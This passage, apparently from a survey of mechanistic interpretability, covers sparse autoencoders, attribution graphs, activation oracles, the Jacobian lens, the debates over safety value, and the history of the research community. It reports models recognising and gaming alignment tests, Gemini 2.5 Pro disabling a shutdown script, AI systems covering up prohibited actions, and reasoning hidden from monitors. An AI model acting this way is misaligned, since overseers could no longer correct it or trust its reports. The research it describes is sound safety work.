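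Feature absorption is a more troublesome fault because it makes a feature's apparent meaning wrong. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on some of them, such as "short". This happens because the sparsity penalty favors lower total activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing "short" with both features takes a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. If the specific feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can represent "short" alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, but the general feature now has an exception that its top examples don't reveal. TopK does not remove the incentive, because it limits the number of active features, and using one instead of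 two leaves room for another. Anyone using the general feature for monitoring would miss the exceptions.

In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed a remedy called the Matryoshka SAE, after the nested dolls. During training, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, as does a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A small dictionary has no room for a feature specific to "short", so its general feature has to be active on that word. This reduced absorption considerably but made reconstruction somewhat worse. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried another fix for shrinkage, using features that output their full value above a learned threshold and zero below it. All of these methods still assume that a good dictionary is sparse.

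### Tracing an answer through Claude

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how the model computes the next ones. To connect features across a layer of neurons, a researcher still has to trace them through the layer's polysemantic neurons. Transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda applied to circuits in 2024, avoid this step. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, and researchers can read the weights between its features much as the Circuits team read the weights between curve detectors.

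In March 2025 Anthropic used this idea to follow whole computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team, including Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, described the method in *Circuit Tracing* and the findings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its transcoder had 30 million features, each of which read from one layer and could write to every later one. To explain an answer, the researchers

1. replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features;
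2. add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt, and fix the attention weights at their original values, so that the output is exactly the model's own;
3. compute how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the answer;
4. remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.

The result is an attribution graph. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up, which avoids the flat spots that trouble gradient methods.

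One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas and capital-name features together activated features that promote "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model had combined a two-step inference with a shortcut. To test this account, the team suppressed the Texas features and put in California features from another prompt, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

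This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the intervention changed the original model and produced the specific answer the graph predicted. However, the graph describes only one prompt, and the team published cases that had worked. By its own estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then they captured only part of the mechanism. The method leaves the correction terms unexplained, and they can be large. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best transcoder without corrections predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also cannot show why a head attended where it did, which is the most interesting part of an induction head. Later in 2025 the team began to trace attention as well, by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

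### SAEs in 2026

Biologists use SAEs to study what models of proteins and DNA have learned from their data. In one study that Anthropic reviewed in 2025, a feature of a protein model responded to the Nudix box, a pattern found in certain enzymes. The feature also activated strongly on a protein that the Swiss-Prot database did not list as having the pattern, but other databases confirmed that it did. This revealed a gap in Swiss-Prot rather than a new biological fact, but other features predicted properties of proteins for reasons researchers do not yet understand.

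Anthropic now uses SAEs to investigate how its own models behave. The company said in June 2026 that its researchers usually start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look at which features were active. Some of these features point to broader tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use such a feature as a probe to monitor other transcripts, or build an attribution graph around it.

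This is awkward because even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of which concern grammar or word choice. In a preliminary study that Anthropic published that month, Kevin Der and colleagues averaged the residual stream over each turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test conversation, a chatbot gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the right answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the old ones.

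## Why AI safety researchers backed interpretability, and who objected

Many backers of mechanistic interpretability came to it from AI safety, a field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. They worried more about a model whose transcripts all look fine than about one whose behavior has already revealed a problem, as it has when Anthropic's researchers look for the features behind a worrying transcript.

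### Why good behavior might not be enough

Training changes a model according to its outputs, so it treats two models the same if they give the same outputs for different reasons. One may be helpful because it has the aims its developers intended, while the other may have different aims but behave well while developers are watching, because they would otherwise retrain it. Safety researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. A capable enough model might recognize most tests and pass them. But the two models would act differently once the tests were over, so they would have to differ internally, and researchers who could read the internals might find the difference.

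As a hypothetical example, suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model is deceptive. If all honest models and 95% of deceptive ones pass a behavioral test, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5%. An internal test that flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones would lower it from 10% to 2.3% if it didn't flag the model. But developers can't measure that 80% detection rate without known deceptive models to test it on.

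In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared relying on models' behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is obviously unreliable. He conceded that nobody had found a general tendency in models to deceive people for the sake of power, although some had lied in experiments that guided their training somewhat artificially. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of evidence for such a tendency, if that evidence exists.

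### Olah's four hopes

Chris Olah's reasons for backing interpretability appeared in November 2019, while Olah was at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported four hopes in Olah's order of importance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

1. **Auditing.** Developers could examine a trained model before releasing it. If it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and try again.
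2. **Deliberate design.** Engineers who understood why their models worked could stop relying on trial and error. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one.
3. **Feedback on process.** Training could reward a model for reaching an answer in the right way, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work.
4. **Microscope AI.** People could train a model on data, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, without ever letting the model act. Olah's example was an interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate, as opposed to its translations.

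To practice auditing, Olah's team played a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example by making it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing the network's mistakes. Researchers have since played versions of this game with language models. Hubinger, however, expected auditing to help only if the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools. The first hope therefore applied more to models that had learned the wrong goal by accident than to deceptive ones.

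The case for interpretability depended on whether people could still understand networks as they grew. Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could read, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He also expected networks to become clearer as they improved, because weak ones lacked room for the right concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He thought this trend would end at about human level, when models began to use concepts foreign to people. The trend soon failed for individual neurons in language models, most of which were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated concepts, though sparse autoencoders later recovered many clear features.

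### Nanda's list

By 2022, AI safety researchers had many more hopes for interpretability. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 theories of impact, or accounts of how the work would do good, in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022). Some were political. A clear example of a deceptive model might persuade skeptics or help companies agree to slow down, and regulators could write better rules if they had tools for checking models. Another was that trustworthy AI systems could interpret more powerful ones.

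A small discussion group that rated the list put speeding up other safety research first, followed by auditing for deception and auditing in general. Microscope AI came 17th, and helping rival developers trust each other came last. Nanda warned against taking these quick ratings seriously, but they show which hopes appealed to people close to the field.

The group disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda wanted to use them on finished models. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even a skilled deceiver might not know how to hide them, just as a person would not know how to hide a thought from mind-reading aliens. If training penalized whatever the tools detected, the tools would stop working. Others thought a model might learn to avoid telltale thoughts anyway. They preferred to use the tools during training, when a penalty might eliminate a clumsy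 deceiver before it became a skilled one.

Amodei later took a position close to Nanda's, comparing interpretability to a hidden test set. He argued that developers should hesitate to train an important model on what the tools show, and shouldn't consult them too often while adjusting its training, because each use leaks some information about the test. This advice largely rules out Olah's third hope.

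### From a guarantee to a brain scan

The most ambitious goal, described in the informal note *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, May 2023), was to establish claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary tests estimate how often a model fails on inputs like the ones tested, while "never" also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Olah thought a complete list of a model's features might make such a claim checkable, because researchers could go through the features instead of an endless supply of inputs. This would require resolving superposition and making the methods work on the largest models. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of failing. AI systems could do much of the work, but people would then have to trust one AI's judgment of another.

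Two years later Amodei asked for something more modest, a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would alternate scans with further training, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. Amodei was confident that this would be possible within five to ten years, but feared that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, and to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies could use part of their lead to work on interpretability.

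In the essay, Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covered at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

### Casper and Segerie

In February 2023 Stephen Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of critical essays (Casper, 2023). Casper gave an interpretability tool credit only if it did a practical job, such as removing a racial bias from a classifier, as well as simpler methods. Most mechanistic work did not try to meet this standard. Researchers chose tasks that a short program could solve, reported the cases that worked, and relied on experts to guess the mechanism. In a large model, guessing the mechanism becomes the hardest part, so Casper argued that mechanistic researchers should concentrate on automating it.

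Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Nanda's list item by item that August. Segerie's general complaint was that for almost every goal on the list, some other method looked more direct. The case was strongest on three points:

- **Deception.** Explaining a circuit such as the one for indirect objects does not help anyone find a deceptive model. There may also be nothing to find at the time of the audit. Segerie quoted an argument of Hubinger's that a deceptive model need not be planning anything, just as a factory-cleaning robot needs no plan for the jungle. It may simply have concluded that pleasing whoever is in charge is a good general strategy.
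- **Lists of features.** Danger is not a property of single features. A feature for guns may belong to a model that recognizes guns in order to warn people. A model could work out that it is being tested from features for the date, its location and its user's needs, all of which it also needs for ordinary work.
- **Alternatives.** Segerie expected the first human-level systems to write out their plans in language, which people could monitor more easily than activations. This alternative works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters.

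In a reply beneath the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Segerie that going through Nanda's list item by item was the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. But the same argument could be used to defend almost any basic research. Ngo also argued that making a system safe by design, which Segerie favored, requires knowing what happens inside it. He accepted one of Segerie's practical points, that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. At one training program in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about it.

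Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended interpretability more specifically, arguing that it could give other safety methods new abilities. For example, two AI systems debating a question could criticize each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. If a model did something alarming, researchers could investigate whether the cause was deception or ignorance. Shah agreed with part of Casper's complaint, since researchers who don't understand a model will fail at a practical task and learn from the failure that they don't understand it.

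Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research mostly sided with the critics. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful. An explanation should capture enough of a model to rebuild one that performs as well as if it had been trained with 90% of the original computation. He estimated that for a model with a trillion parameters, such an explanation would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary later reached only 10% on this measure, even though the measure did not require anyone to understand the features.

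Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah, and that it was better to keep many possible benefits in mind than to plan backward from one fragile account of how the research would help. In a later review of the essay, Segerie called some of its claims incorrect and was more hopeful about progress, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Segerie still stood by the essay's view of the community's priorities.

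### Could it speed up AI?

A method that helps people understand models may also help them build more powerful ones. Hubinger raised this worry with Olah in 2019, and Olah agreed that interpretability would probably speed up AI. But he argued that it would do so only if engineers who understand their models can outperform automated trial and error. That advantage would also give the field a reason to design models deliberately, which should make them safer.

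That answer holds only if the same understanding serves both purposes equally well. Segerie doubted that it does, because developers can measure capability clearly but not safety, and so can apply an insight to capability sooner. As examples, Segerie cited better architectures that researchers had designed with the help of knowledge about induction heads, and a method very similar to an interpretability tool that made models run faster. Another researcher whom Segerie quoted knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory, but expected more as trial and error on large models became too expensive.

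### The complexity objection

In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the mechanistic approach was a mistake. In their view, large models are complex systems with countless weak connections, so researchers should start from their overall patterns. Similarly, meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

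Another objection was that leading models are too large to explain briefly. Their weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If such a short explanation were possible, nobody would need such a large model. Compression also discards rare cases first, and those are often the dangerous ones.

Olah never accepted the demand for billionfold compression. He had imagined an explanation as long as an operating system's code, which programmers work on without holding it all in mind. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because feature absorption could cause a monitor built on a feature for deception to miss them.

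Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed the record, from feature visualization to sparse autoencoders, and called the returns "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh a judgment of what researchers have learned, because they have confirmed specific predictions about induction heads and about how Claude works out a state capital. It is a fairer judgment of the field's safety tools. In one Google DeepMind study, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

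As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Two years earlier, Olah had described the risk of starting from such high-level concepts. In an image network, a probe for dogs' heads works well in a layer that has only detected snouts, fur and eyes, so the researcher mistakenly concludes that the layer contains a dog head detector. Olah also wanted to study large-scale structure eventually, but by building on small circuits that researchers had already checked.

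Other critics argued that models are too complex, even in principle, to predict from their internals. *The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that there may be no shortcut to predicting a complex agent, and that the most efficient method is to run it in its actual environment. With a dangerous agent, this is what developers most want to avoid. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a network could in principle hide a deception as securely as a cipher hides a message, but argues that training finds only certain kinds of algorithms, which need not include the worst case.

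### What became of the hopes

Developers went on to build agents rather than rely on microscope AI, as Olah had half expected. A smaller version of the idea survived in science. Later in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters.

Even supporters of interpretability became less hopeful about understanding a model completely. Nanda had moved to Google DeepMind to lead its mechanistic interpretability team, which has since changed its strategy. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda described going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", with interpretability as one useful safety tool among many. A survey that the University of Oxford announced in November 2026 similarly argues that understanding models is not a solution to AI safety by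 itself, but could help people find hidden behaviors and correct what models have learned.

Olah's first hope for interpretability, that it could be used to audit models, has lasted best, and Amodei's 2027 target is a version of it. As of December 2026, Anthropic's published methods fall well short of that target. Its 2025 attribution graphs worked for only about a quarter of prompts, and its researchers usually start from a transcript that someone has already found worrying. To show that it has met the target, Anthropic would have to report what share of a model's problems its tools find without such a hint, and how often they raise false alarms.

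## Full understanding or usefulness now

In May 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. One reason was that failing to find a plan to deceive people inside a model is weak evidence that none exists, although finding one would be important. Researchers may miss such a plan because sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained and because backup heads can take over from heads that researchers remove. Nanda thought behavioral tests were unreliable too, so he wanted developers to combine several imperfect methods, an approach called defense in depth.

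Suppose a behavioral test, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and a probe on its activations each miss 30% of deceptive models. If they fail independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of deceptive models get past all three. If they all miss the same models, 30% still get through. An internal method can therefore be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as it fails in different cases.

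Wiblin introduced the July 2025 interview with Nanda by writing that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to "muddle through", given other techniques to fill the gaps. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Nanda saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees that some people wanted.

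### DeepMind's rules for choosing problems

That December, Nanda and seven coauthors from Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned this outlook into a research strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025). They explained that the team had spent the past year moving away from reverse-engineering whole networks, disappointed by both its own progress and that of others. Most existing methods also struggled with the behavior that now mattered, that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complex environments.

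Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misbehavior on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to being tested and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate rose to about 8%. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misbehavior, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehavior that the tests then found. Nanda and colleagues doubted this but said that researchers have to check for it.

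They recommended that researchers

- choose a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help people prepare for AGI, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developers;
- choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that would show progress toward that goal, such as finding an objective that other researchers have secretly trained into a model;
- try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail;
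- limit open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms the findings.

A proxy task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. DeepMind's team thought it had failed to meet this standard in 2024, when it spent months reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how low the error had to be. It cut back that work after poor results on practical tasks. A proxy can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a strategic deceiver.

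The advice to start simple came partly from a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving math problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. That looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority over the math, the model always complied. Nobody had to look at an activation. (The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt.)

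### Asking questions about activations

A researcher who suspects that a model is hiding something would like to ask its activations a question and get an answer in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one activation vector v from the original model to the residual stream h at each placeholder:

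h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 200, this adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of v. The oracle gets the direction of the activation but not its size, so activations from different layers can't overwhelm the rest of the prompt.

The oracle then trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a chatbot received, such as what tone it should use. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion.

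For one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. It recovered hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four tasks it did at least as well as every other method, including ones that use only the model's outputs, such as prompting the model to continue the phrase "The secret is".

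Even so, the oracle got the secret word wrong four times out of five, and its wrong answers are fluent too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists several problems that make oracles hard to use, including hallucination, vagueness and the lack of a way to verify that an answer is faithful. An oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone who had read the text could. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word is not in the text, but many other questions do not.

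In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built a partial check into training. They trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the text could still contain false details. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model had recognized a test without saying so, and they confirmed their findings with other methods.

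### The Jacobian lens

An older shortcut, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final vector into scores for the next token. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. That assumption often fails in early layers, and the lens then gives nonsense.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the change. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute how a small change in the residual stream at position t would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, and average the result:

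J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

They used 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last steps, which gives a ranked list of words.

As a toy example, let the residual stream have two entries, and let the final layer score "cat" by the first entry and "dog" by the second. Suppose the layers between a middle layer and the final layer swap the entries. An activation of (0, 3) at the middle layer then makes the model more likely to say "cat". The logit lens ignores the swap and reads the activation as "dog". The Jacobian lens multiplies by the swap first, gets (3, 0), and reads it as "cat".

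Averaging gradients across prompts keeps what an activation generally disposes the model to say, while a gradient on a single prompt mixes this with the activation's effects specific to that text.

When prompted to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 output only the numbers. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens detected a bug in code the model was reading and an attempt to manipulate the model through search results. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

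Gurnee and colleagues compared these representations to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its processing available for speech and deliberate reasoning. When they suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. That is better evidence than the word lists because it shows that the representations the lens reads affect the model's behavior. The researchers did not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, and they took no position on whether the model has experiences.

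The lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Some positions in the text add very noisy gradients to the average. In October 2026 Anthropic published a version that computes a separate average for each cluster of similar activations and mostly discards the bad clusters. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

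None of these methods explains how the network computes anything. An oracle's answer or a list of words interprets one state and leaves the rest of the network unexplained.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of decomposing a model completely. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially over the past year toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also does basic research on how models think and how they generalize from training.

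Lindsey gave monitoring as one reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things.

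The trend also affects DeepMind's advice, because reading a model's written reasoning, the easy method that worked on Gemini, will probably fail more often. DeepMind's rules allow for this by having researchers move on to other methods when simple ones fail.

### Gao's reply

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on GPT-4's sparse autoencoders, answered DeepMind within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao, writing for himself rather than OpenAI, defended the aim of fully understanding how networks work. He compared partial methods to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger can show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thought partial methods give a few bits of evidence per experiment, which may not be enough to tell whether a model is scheming.

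The other argument was that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. A method that nobody understands may fail without warning on the next kind of model.

Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work toward the stricter ones. Gao admitted that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than the one before it.

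A commenter on the essay asked what full understanding would mean. A model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even answering one question about the model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer, which is difficult when parts of a network compensate for each other. The commenter saw little difference between aiming for a fairly reliable answer and taking the pragmatic approach.

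### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao's best evidence was an OpenAI project that changed the networks instead of the tools. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The team trained small transformers in which nearly all weights were zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections.

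One of the resulting circuits closes quotation marks in Python code, and a person can check each of its steps. In Python, a string that opens with a single quote has to end with one. A neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

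Gao compared such circuits with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 26 heads with 64 channels each. The new circuits explain behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher can often understand one in a day. The test of the new circuits was also somewhat harder. The earlier test replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, which still contained information about the task, such as the fact that a name comes next. OpenAI's team used averages over the whole training text instead, which removes most of that information.

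Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and OpenAI's team had trouble making them larger without losing the clear circuits. Neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits. The method also produces new models rather than explaining existing ones, although the team has tried to link a sparse model's activations to those of an ordinary one. Gao accepted that the approach cannot reach the largest models by itself. The team hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters. In January 2026 other researchers published AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, some of which had still not been interpreted.

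### What would change their minds

Nanda and colleagues said they would welcome a complicated method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, if it verifiably worked on an important proxy task. They also said that they were assuming the first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models, and that this assumption could fail. They conceded that the most valuable discoveries might come from undirected research, though their own team disagreed about this. Richard Ngo pressed the point in a comment, as he had in his earlier reply to Segerie.

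Gao wrote that full understanding "might not even be possible," but did not name a result that would show the ambitious program to be mistaken. If scores on the strict measures stayed at zero through years of serious work, the case for the program would look much weaker. Some supporters would wait a long time before drawing that conclusion. One commenter would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labor.

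DeepMind's team argued that too few researchers were working pragmatically, so the next researcher should take that approach. It never asked everyone to stop reverse-engineering. The argument depends on what other researchers are doing, and Anthropic's change of priorities makes it less convincing in December 2026 than it was a year earlier.

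## Communities, careers and money in interpretability

DeepMind's advice to new researchers depended on what others in the field were doing. By the end of 2025 the field was large, and many of its members came from two groups that had studied the same language models for years but had little contact with each other.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

When Olah's team first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning research was mostly about images. At ICML, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers that year cited the main computer vision conference as cited any language conference. Interpretability in vision usually meant saliency maps, which were attracting growing skepticism, so the new term described a real difference in method. The difference was much smaller in language research, where people already studied neurons, attention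 heads and directions.

By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four meanings:

1. research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from its input to its output;
2. any research on a network's internals;
3. any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
4. any interpretability research, especially on language models.

Whether a study counts as mechanistic depends on the meaning:

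| Study | Causal mechanisms | Internals | Community | All interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | no | no | no | yes |
| Probes for parts of speech in BERT | no | yes | no | yes |
| Patching for gender bias in GPT-2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Induction heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some researchers want a stricter version of the first meaning, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Even induction heads would fail that test, because they are only one part of the path.

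The workshops adopted something close to the second meaning. The call for papers for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed any work that improves "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". A guide for newcomers, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, explains that the term used to mean reverse-engineering, which people now call "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. An old claim that mechanistic interpretability could detect deceptive alignment may therefore have been about reverse-engineering a whole model, not training a probe. One commenter thought it perverse to use the term for probes that reveal no mechanism. But the broad meaning is convenient for researchers because they can give up reverse-engineering, as DeepMind's team largely did, and stay in the field.

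### The forums and the language conferences

Language researchers started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

The newcomers arrived after Olah's colleagues turned from images to language models in 2021. Many had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. They often came out of concern about AI safety. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and met on chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed wider publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers may have taken the academics' absence as a lack of interest,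 while many academics did not know the other community was growing. Reading lists in popular beginners' guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so they left out most earlier research on language models.

When the newcomers began to publish at conferences in 2023, academics complained that they were rediscovering old results. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked on the gender-bias study, wrote that a paper on representation engineering ignored about five years of research on its subject. Hendrycks later recommended representation engineering over the mechanistic approach.

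The complaint was partly justified. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts by Meng et al., but Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had both used it in 2020. Language researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors by 2018, five years before the method became popular. The work on induction heads was a real advance, though, because it explained how two attention heads work together, while earlier studies had described heads one at a time.

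The newcomers thought of themselves as different but found it hard to say how. In the guide, Nanda did not strictly define mechanistic interpretability but wrote that it "feels distinct", pointing to its culture, "research taste" and standards of evidence. Nanda also counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the method for editing facts, although the editing work relied on patching. Andreas suspected that the difference lay mainly in the authors' social networks.

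The groups have since moved closer together. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and its 2025 competition used a benchmark that people from both communities had built. Nanda, Wiegreffe and Geiger were among the listed organizers of the 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. Academics also adopted the newcomers' label, which helped them attract students and grants. Mechanistic researchers moved less toward the academic community. In slides from November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that these researchers rarely attended the language conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations.

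### Ten weeks in Berkeley

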